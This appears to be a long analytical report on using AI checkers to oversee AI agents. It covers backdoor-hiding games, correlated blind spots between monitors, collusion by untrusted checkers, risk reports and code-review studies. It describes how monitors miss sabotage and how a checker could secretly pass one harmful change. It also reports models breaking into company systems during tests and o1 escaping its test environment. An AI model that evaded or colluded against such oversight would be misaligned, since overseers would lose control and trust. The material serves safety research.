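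Carlsmith considers superhuman strategies the central obstacle to restricting an AI agent's options. He means ways of seeking power that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as a problem while the agent was carrying them out. People cannot block a strategy in advance if they could not have thought of it, but a reviewer might still recognise it as a problem and stop it. Human review fails too when the reviewer cannot recognise the problem, as when experts took AlphaGo's best-known move for a blunder.

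Thorough checks may also be too expensive to run on everything an agent does. Suppose a company checks a random fifth of an agent's actions. If a plan needs 30 harmful actions, the company will almost certainly check at least one of them. If it needs only three, the chance that the company checks none of them is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Checks can also be too slow if the agent can do all the damage before the first result arrives.

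Carlsmith thinks computing power can largely solve the problems of cost and speed, because automated checkers are much cheaper and faster than people. For example, after Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed nearly 400 years of full-time work.

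More computing power doesn't help if the checker can't understand what it reads. Carlsmith concludes that reliably blocking a superintelligence would take superhuman work, either to recognise its strategies as they happen or to anticipate them. A combination of people and weaker or more specialised systems could do this work, without another superintelligent agent. The program that checks a 200,000-line proof about an operating system already does something no person could do reliably, and it has no goals. But nobody knows whether such tools could together cover everything a superintelligence might try. Carlsmith advises being very sceptical of any plan that depends on restricting a superintelligence without better-than-human help from systems that people can trust.

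### A game of hiding and finding backdoors

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which one model, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. For general ability, they used each model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo scores come from chess. If one side is D points weaker, its chance of winning is

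1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

The game closest to a checker's work used 225 short programs from programming competitions. The Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one input the Houdini chose. The researchers removed all comments from the code, asked the Guard five times whether the program contained a backdoor, and took the majority answer. The Houdini won if its backdoor worked and the Guard didn't flag it. Fourteen models played both roles.

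The other games were Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer; Debate, in which a judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers; and Wargames, a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

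The figure for Debate is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Engels and colleagues estimated these win rates by fitting lines to their results and extending them. The fourteen models spanned only 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. In these estimates, the overseers also work up to the strongest model through intermediate ones, using whatever number of steps gave the best result.

The observed results for backdoors were less alarming, since even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard. This kind of improvement stops once every backdoor works. The 10 per cent estimate assumes that the trend continues anyway, so it may be too pessimistic unless stronger models also learn to hide their backdoors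 better.

In other ways the game was too easy for the Guards. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and each was in a single short program, whereas real attacks can spread across several files. The models also played saboteurs only because the researchers had told them to. The game had no penalty for false alarms, so a Guard that called every program malicious would never have lost. The scores therefore don't show whether any Guard would be usable in a company where backdoors are rare.

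In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped the Guard (the checker) more than the Houdini (the agent), but in the backdoor game it helped the Houdini more. If the backdoor result also holds for real code, a company that moves both its agent and its checker to the same better model will be less protected.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

A company that doubts its checker could add a second one, but this helps only if the second checker makes different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how similar different models' mistakes are.

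Simple agreement is a poor measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will be right together or wrong together on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure from research on image recognition, error consistency, allows for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The measure is 0 if the models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect each model's confidence.

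Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions didn't seem to explain it, and the researchers leave the cause open.

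They also had nine models act as judges, marking written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from a small model in its own family as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

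A checker with this bias would be most lenient towards mistakes it would have made itself. If an agent and its checker both wrongly treat an old method of storing passwords as secure, the agent will use it in the login program and the checker will approve it, even if neither intends any harm.

This evidence is limited because multiple-choice questions are very different from code review and the models are now old. The study also shows only a correlation between a model's similarity to its judge and high marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities. The results are a good reason to expect checkers to share blind spots, but they don't show how often two checkers would miss the same backdoor.

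### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of backdoors, and the company holds back any change that either of them flags. Using error consistency, the chance that both miss a given backdoor is

0.1² + k × 0.1 × 0.9

| Similarity of mistakes (k) | Chance that both miss a backdoor | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
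| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A company that assumed the mistakes were unrelated would expect to miss one backdoor in 100. If k were actually 0.5, it would miss more than five times as many.

The second checker also raises false alarms. If each checker flags 1 per cent of harmless changes, and their false alarms are unrelated, the company will get 199 false alarms per 10,000 harmless changes instead of 100. It could therefore have nearly twice as many false alarms to review, while getting half the benefit it expected from adding the second checker.

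More accurate checkers can still be the better choice when their k is higher. If two checkers each missed 30 per cent of backdoors and had a k of 0.1, about 11 per cent of backdoors would get past both, twice as many as with the better pair with a k of 0.5. As models improve, a second opinion from another model may add less, but the pair can still miss fewer backdoors overall.

Anthropic's study of dangerous commands gives a rough real-world example. The human testers stopped only six of the roughly 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, so some commands apparently looked harmless to both.

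A company can measure this overlap by giving both checkers the same planted backdoors. Out of 100 backdoors, the pair above would both miss about one if their mistakes were unrelated, and five or six if k were 0.5. The test covers only the kinds of backdoor that somebody thought to plant. The company could also choose checkers that work in different ways. Lily, the fuzzing tool, monitors a program's requests to the operating system, so it is less likely than a second language model to fail on the same misleading code.

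The same arithmetic applies to evidence that an AI system is safe. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes all five is one in 100,000. But suppose all five rely on the model being unable to tell a test from real use. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a dangerous model can tell the difference and will behave well in every test, the chance of missing it is at least 2 per cent, however many similar tests the company adds.

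*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research by AI agents will be especially prone to this problem. Copies of a model share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and even different models often share data and training methods. An overall safety assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if every result in it were correct.

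### Defenders that change sides

In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano argued that if AI systems outperform people at short tasks, people will come to rely on AI to prevent or contain bad behaviour by other AI. If alignment faults are widespread, the defending systems will have them too, and may join the systems they guard against. He thought this was quite different from preventing human crime, because AI systems that didn't care about people would be doing almost all the work, including enforcement.

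Christiano also pointed out that many AI systems could each do better at their own short tasks by undermining the people who evaluate them. The more of them did so, even without conspiring, the harder it would be to use AI evaluators to catch the others.

Carlsmith distinguishes trusted from untrusted workers, following research by Greenblatt and colleagues. People can assume that a trusted worker, such as a human or a very weak AI system like GPT-4, isn't secretly trying to defeat their safety measures. A second copy of the overseen agent is untrusted. A company can still get some use from untrusted checkers, for instance by mixing in outputs it knows to be bad and confirming that the checkers report them.

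Carlsmith thinks such precautions could be useful, particularly with weaker systems, but calls relying on them with a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game". The company would need to recognise superhuman ways of colluding, but it brought in the checkers because it couldn't recognise superhuman strategies.

A checker without goals would have nothing to gain from siding with the agent, which is probably the best argument for the design that Bengio and colleagues propose. But whether the checker lacks goals depends on its training, and their theorem gives useful assurance against hidden goals only if two factors that nobody has measured are small. The cheaper version of their plan, which continues the training of an existing model, might start with a model that has the same faults as the agent. Even a checker without goals can share the agent's unintentional mistakes if both learned from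 the same data.

Myopia is a weaker safeguard against collusion. A myopic checker has no incentive to help the agent now in return for a later benefit, but it could still side with the agent if doing so increased its immediate reward. Suppose a company rewards both its agent and its checker when users don't complain within an hour. Both then benefit from keeping users quiet for that hour, whether or not the work is sound, and they don't need to communicate to do it. The company can avoid this by training the checker only on old cases with known answers, which the agent can't influence. That removes the shared incentive, but it doesn't guarantee that the checker learned a short-term goal.

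Christiano was fairly positive about narrow systems with short-term goals. He thought deliberately focusing on them could considerably delay the point when alignment problems become fatal, though not indefinitely.

### Building up from weaker systems

Carlsmith's plan depends on using that time well. It starts with AI systems that are too weak to overcome people's safeguards but capable enough to speed up safety research. Because these systems are limited, people have a much better chance of recognising anything harmful they try. The systems then help people build trustworthy checkers for the next generation, and so on. Even an early system that is only average at most things might be good enough at one, such as hacking, to do harm that people wouldn't notice.

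This is why he wants developers to rely heavily on option restriction only with the early systems. People will need each generation's help to restrict what the next can do, so the motives of each generation matter for the safety of the next. Work on safe motives therefore has to succeed well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The mathematical model in Engels and colleagues' paper shows when building up in this way pays off. Suppose the strongest agent is 500 Elo points above the first trusted checker, and the developers divide this gap into n equal steps. At each step, the current checker oversees a slightly stronger system, which becomes the next checker if oversight succeeds. Suppose also that general ability helps both sides equally, and that a checker has an advantage of A points over an agent of the same ability. The chance that every step succeeds is

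[1 + 10^((500/n − A)/400)]⁻ⁿ

| Number of steps | Success with a 200-point advantage | Success with an 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 18% | 92% |
| 3 | 16% | 93% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but every added step is another chance to fail. With the small advantage, building up hardly helps, and too many steps make failure more likely. With the large advantage, two steps nearly halve the chance of failure. Building up therefore works well only if checking is much easier than deceiving a checker of equal ability. In the backdoor game, the Guards started with an advantage, but it shrank as the models improved.

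The formula also multiplies the probabilities for each step, which assumes that the steps fail independently. But a fault that one checker misses may carry over into the next, which would then be likely to miss it too. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such links could make errors grow or shrink from step to step.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how using AI agents to assess other agents could go wrong even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. In their example, the first agent helps to show that the second is safe, the second helps with the third, and people hand over more of the work each time. Training on human approval tends to leave in place the mistakes that people don't notice, so the assessments become convincing but too optimistic. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the company might already have deployed a dangerous system by then.

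Checkers without goals wouldn't solve this problem, because the mistakes aren't deliberate. Checks with clear answers would help more. For example, a programmer can try a reported password, whichever generation of AI found it. There is no such test for a judgement that the next model has safe motives, and Carlsmith's plan depends on that judgement being right at every stage.

### How much assurance present safeguards give

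Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the chance that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's safeguards include monitors that review transcripts afterwards, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block some actions as they happen.

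Anthropic is less confident about these safeguards in the worst case. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in particular contexts. It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, though it thinks severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to exist. A Claude model checking another Claude model would also be most likely to share its faults in this case.

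METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined these arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

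The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. If, as METR concludes, the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, that protection will weaken as models improve. Checkers will then have to prevent the harm, which METR doesn't think they are doing yet.

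The search for past break-ins shows how hard it is to know what a checker has missed. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. That search had missed a group of transcripts, in which the company later found a fourth incident. The much larger search found all four again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because finding four out of four known incidents rules out only miss rates above about 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

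Better tests would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

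## Whether a checker can remain useful without becoming an agent

A company whose checker keeps missing problems can let it open more files, run the suspect program, investigate anything it flags and retain information between checks. Each of these changes may make the checker more useful, but also makes it more like the agent it checks.

### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised the institute where Yudkowsky worked for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He proposed building "tools" instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. He argued that both tools and agents first calculate which action would maximise a chosen measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows it to a person. If programmers can separate calculating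 the best action from carrying it out, they can build a system that does only the calculation.

Some critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why. People can let it collect some kinds itself once experience shows that this is safe.

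Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds simpler in English than it would be in mathematics. Google Maps searches a known network of roads, but a general planner can't examine every possible plan, so it needs clever ways to choose which ones to consider. Presenting the result is also difficult, because people can't check that a recommended DNA sequence will cure cancer. If designers scored the tool's explanations by how well the user's beliefs match what happens, a self-fulfilling prediction would score well. Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool, giving the example of a car's stability control, which brakes a wheel without waiting for the driver to agree.

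*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for a goal uses the most effective resources available, including the AI itself. A tool that looks for the best plan may therefore recommend that its owner let it act.

These objections are stronger against planners than against checkers. A checker judges one proposed action without searching through all possible actions, and it can return a number and a line of code instead of a plan that people must take on trust. But a company that asks its checker how to make the whole website safe is asking for a plan, and the objections apply again.

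*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made a broader case against assuming that advanced AI must be an agent. Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, with agents as one kind of product among many. One service would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could reach superhuman ability without a single agent in charge.

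Drexler also argued that developers can optimise advice without optimising it to be persuasive. An adviser rewarded for what eventually happens has a reason to manipulate its client, while one that estimates what would happen under each option does not. The same distinction applies to a checker that estimates what a command would do. He conceded that competition may still favour messages that appeal to clients for bad reasons, that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of these services.

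### What agents gain by choosing

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gives the best-known argument that AI agents will outcompete tool AIs. The argument is partly economic. Customers would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it, and having a person approve each step slows the work. If human approval takes half the time in a process, speeding up the rest can never make the process more than twice as fast.

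A fast AI checker delays work much less than a human checker does. If an agent works for nine minutes and its checker takes one, removing the checker would make the work only 11 per cent faster. But if a later agent needs one minute for the same job, the checker takes half the time, and a company has a much stronger reason to skip it. Checkers therefore have to get faster as agents do.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns and reasons better if it can choose which parts of an input to study, how long to think, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. For instance, AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, given enough experience, because it can learn not to act when acting doesn't help.

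Suppose a fault entered a program somewhere in its last 1,000 versions. A reviewer that tests versions at random may need hundreds of tests. One that tests the middle version, then the middle of the half that must contain the fault, and so on, needs about ten. It needs fewer tests only because it chooses each one based on the last result. However, a few lines of ordinary code can make these choices, and nobody would call that code an agent in any worrying sense.

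Gwern's essay uses the word "action" broadly enough to include attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some words of its input than to others. A predictor with no stake in the outcome could also use attention, so many of the listed advantages are available to a checker that makes no choices outside its own computation. Extra options also have a drawback for a checker that the short proof leaves out, because its owners must then consider whether it might use them against the company.

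Gwern's warning about data is harder to answer. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of such mistakes. A system trained on those records may be "safe" only in the sense that it isn't an agent. If a checker is trained on a company's history, its training data might include no sabotage. Planted backdoors can supply only some of the missing examples.

Gwern's argument has predicted AI products better than Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default. The leading companies now sell agents, because customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This argument is a reason to expect trouble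 from checkers trained on hard tasks with rewards for success, but it applies less to a predictor whose training doesn't reward achieving results.

### Reviewers that read and reviewers that investigate

Unlike a simple reviewer, an investigating one can read more of the program, run code, and decide what to look at next. Only the last of these abilities clearly makes it more of an agent, because a fixed program can collect extra files or run tests for a checker.

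A checker works better when it can read more. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check all its internal code changes, and Trębacz (2025) reported in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that reviewers with access to the whole repository did much better than those given only the changed lines.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this benefit depends on letting the reviewer explore. The paper's system, PRGuard, takes a language model through a fixed series of steps. Ordinary code collects related parts of the program, such as functions that call the changed one. The model identifies a possible flaw, and a separate call to the model checks it against the evidence. PRGuard never runs the program under review. The model can request missing definitions by name a limited number of times, but it can't start its own searches.

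The researchers compared the full system with the same models reading only the changed lines, on 19 changes with known flaws.

| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw, changed lines only | 13 | 10 |
| Found the flaw, full PRGuard | 14 | 12 |
| Found it and gave sound evidence, changed lines only | 6 | 6 |
| Found it and gave sound evidence, full PRGuard | 12 | 10 |

The extra material barely changed how many flaws the models found, but roughly doubled the number they could support with evidence. It helped more when the flaw was something missing, such as a check that a customer owns an order. On 12 changes of this kind, when the models saw only the changed lines, the first blocked one, for the wrong reason, and the second blocked none. With the full system, the first blocked six and the second five. But PRGuard also blocked 8 to 10 per cent of harmless changes, which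 would be far too many for a company where backdoors are rare.

Chen and colleagues also gave seven flawed changes to a commercial Codex agent that could search the whole repository and use tools freely. The agent reviewed each change twice. In four cases, the decisive evidence was elsewhere in the files that the change touched, and the agent found three of the four flaws. In the other three cases, the evidence was in comparable code with no direct link to the change, and the agent found none of the flaws, although it often blocked the change for other reasons. Seven hand-picked cases aren't enough to rank the two designs, but they show that freedom to search doesn't ensure that a reviewer looks in the right place.

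A much larger test provides some evidence the other way. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into nine major projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Agents built on eight models found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws. With the same model, replacing OpenAI's general coding agent with its security plugin, set to scan the changes without running anything, lowered the share by 8.3 percentage points. Anthropic's security harness, a more elaborate set of instructions and tools around the model, raised the share by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

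The 8.3 points are the closest available measure of how much performance is lost by restricting a reviewer, but they are only a rough guide. The plugin scored lower mostly because it reported nothing, so it may just have been more cautious, and it also differs from the general agent in other ways. In 68 per cent of all misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but had explained it wrongly. More freedom to explore would not obviously have helped in those cases, because the agent had already found the right place.

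*AgenticSCR* (Charoenwet, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with a language model prompted once, using 144 code changes. A comment counted as correct if it gave the right place, the right type of flaw and a relevant explanation. The agent's comments were correct 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent for the single-prompt reviewer. But the agent wrote 211 comments and the single-prompt reviewer wrote 652, so the agent produced fewer correct comments in total, about 37 to 45. The two reviewers also used different models. An agent without the added security rules and the second stage that discards weak comments wrote about 1,100 comments, which suggests that these additions, and not agency alone, made the full version more selective.

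None of these studies isolates the effect of running code. The best evidence for that is still DARPA's competition, where a working attack was a better guide than a model's opinion. A company can get much of this benefit without an agent if a checker names a suspicious input and a fixed program tries it in a sandbox. An agent probably has a large advantage with complicated attacks, which need many attempts, each based on the last.

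### Guardrails that learn on the job

Some researchers want safety systems to have more agency. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents on the internet, calls for guardrails with "more agentic capabilities", in particular deliberate reasoning about an action's context and risks, and learning that continues throughout the guardrail's use. It argues that fixed filters can't keep up with agents whose behaviour and surroundings keep changing.

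AGrail, for example, writes its own safety checks while an agent is working, and stores past unsafe behaviour and improved checks in a memory. GuardAgent receives a rule in ordinary language, plans how to enforce it and writes code to do so, drawing on a memory of earlier cases.

A checker can reason at length without having goals, just as a predictor can reason at length before it gives a probability. Continual learning is more of a problem. If a checker keeps whichever rules worked well in use, the process selects it for the consequences of its verdicts, which violates consequence invariance. Memory also weakens myopia, because what the checker does today can affect its reviews next month.

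Adding confirmed incidents to the data for a new training run would avoid both problems, but new kinds of attack would get through in the meantime.

### A predictor in a loop

Even if a predictor has no goals, a short program can turn it into part of an agent. Suppose the company's server is nearly full, and a predictor gives these estimates.

| Command | Chance of enough disk space tomorrow | Chance of losing needed records |
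|---|---|---|
| Delete "old backups" | 99% | 2% |
| Move the folder to another disk | 95% | 0.2% |
| Do nothing | 5% | 0.1% |

A guardrail uses the last column to decide whether to allow a command that somebody else proposed. Another program could instead use the middle column to choose a command itself. It would run the one with the highest figure, here the deletion, then get new estimates and choose again. That program would pursue disk space for as long as it ran, without regard for the records. The predictor gives the same answers in both cases, and nobody has trained it to pursue a goal. This is why the theorem behind Scientist AI excludes agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

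Yudkowsky has described such a planner as one line of "outer shell command" away from being very dangerous. Carlsmith replies that the wrong command could make many things dangerous, including an AI system whose goals are good. He argues that a system that can be turned into something dangerous does not necessarily raise the same concerns about motives as the dangerous thing itself.

If the checker is a hidden schemer, the company must guard against the checker itself, but if it is a predictor that can be turned into an agent, the company must guard against anyone who can write the loop that does so. The company can restrict access to the predictor, limit the number of questions and keep records of them, but these precautions protect only its own copy. If the predictor is very capable and other people can obtain or build one like it, some of them will put it in a loop, for the economic reasons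 that Gwern describes.

The kind of question put to the checker inside the loop also matters. A checker asked what would happen if a command ran has to forecast the result, while one asked what a skilled engineer would do next has to imitate the engineer, which may bring in the engineer's aims. Gwern considered the danger of agents emerging inside tools mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

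Checkers often contain loops in which a model reads a file, decides which one to open next and continues until it reaches a verdict. PRGuard has a small loop of this kind, with a fixed limit and no ability to change anything. A checker that can only read a sealed copy of the code still chooses a series of actions, so it is an agent by the definition used here, but a weak one, with some goal-directedness and hardly any affordances.

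### Role and nature

Most checkers in use today are ordinary language models, often from the same family as the agents they check. According to Trębacz, OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are part of the same Codex model. Assigning the model to review code does not by itself change its dispositions.

| | Answers one question at a time | Chooses a series of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained without a stake in the outcome | A guardrail's source of estimates | The same predictor in a planning loop |
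| Language model trained to complete tasks | A yes-or-no reviewer | A coding agent |

A narrow role provides some protection. A reviewer that can answer only "pass" or "flag" can't run commands, write to files or persuade anyone with a long argument. If it also starts each review without any memory, it will have difficulty carrying out a multi-step plan.

A model that wanted to help the agent it oversees could do so even in the narrowest checking role, since one wrong "pass" may be enough. It could approve the one change that mattered and judge all the others honestly. Copies of the same model might even make the same choice without communicating. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something, and he was surely right about a route planner with readable code. With a language model, developers can remove the software that executes its commands, which is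 roughly the separation he recommended, but any effect training had on the model's preferences remains in its weights.

### Measuring agency

If a system can serve as a checker and still be an agent, a company would want a test for agency. Two definitions from researchers in causal modelling come closest to such a test.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. One example is a mouse that can go left or right across icy ground to reach some cheese. If the experimenters move the cheese, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse learns to choose differently. A falling stone is not an agent under this definition, because it would fall the same way whatever lay below it. The definition allows time for learning, so a test may involve retraining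 the system under the new conditions.

Developers could apply something like a test of consequence invariance to a checker. They could train two copies on the same code with the same correct answers, one in a setting where a "flag" stops the change and the other where it has no effect. A disinterested predictor should give the same estimates in both settings. If the estimates differed by more than chance, that would be strong evidence that training had taught the checker to choose its verdicts partly for their effects.

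Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because developers can test only the consequences they think of, and a model that recognised the test could behave as expected. The definition also requires care, because a photo sorter retrained with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped would change its answers too. Whether that makes it an agent depends on whether the labels count as part of the world it influences.

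MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. In simplified form, with p as the probability that the best-fitting version of this assumption gives to the choice the system actually made, the score is the average of

log₂ p − log₂(1 ÷ number of options)

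A score of zero means that the assumption predicts no better than guessing.

If a checker is right 90 per cent of the time and the observer assumes that it aims at accuracy, it scores about 0.53 bits per verdict. A perfect checker would score 1, the maximum for two options. By this measure a good checker is highly goal-directed towards accuracy, which is harmless, so a single score for "agency" would not help the company. The company would have to name the goals it fears and measure each one.

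Rare sabotage would barely raise the score. Suppose a checker secretly favoured the agent on one change in 10,000 and judged the rest on their merits. Assuming that it wanted to help the agent would let an observer predict that one verdict perfectly, but wouldn't help predict the others. The score for the goal of helping the agent would be about 0.0001 bits per verdict, far too small to distinguish from ordinary mistakes.

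Both approaches can identify some checkers as agents, but neither can prove that a checker isn't one. The company can verify a checker's role much more easily, because engineers can use ordinary methods to establish whether it can write to a disk, reach the network, keep a memory or decide how long to run, and they can check again after every update.
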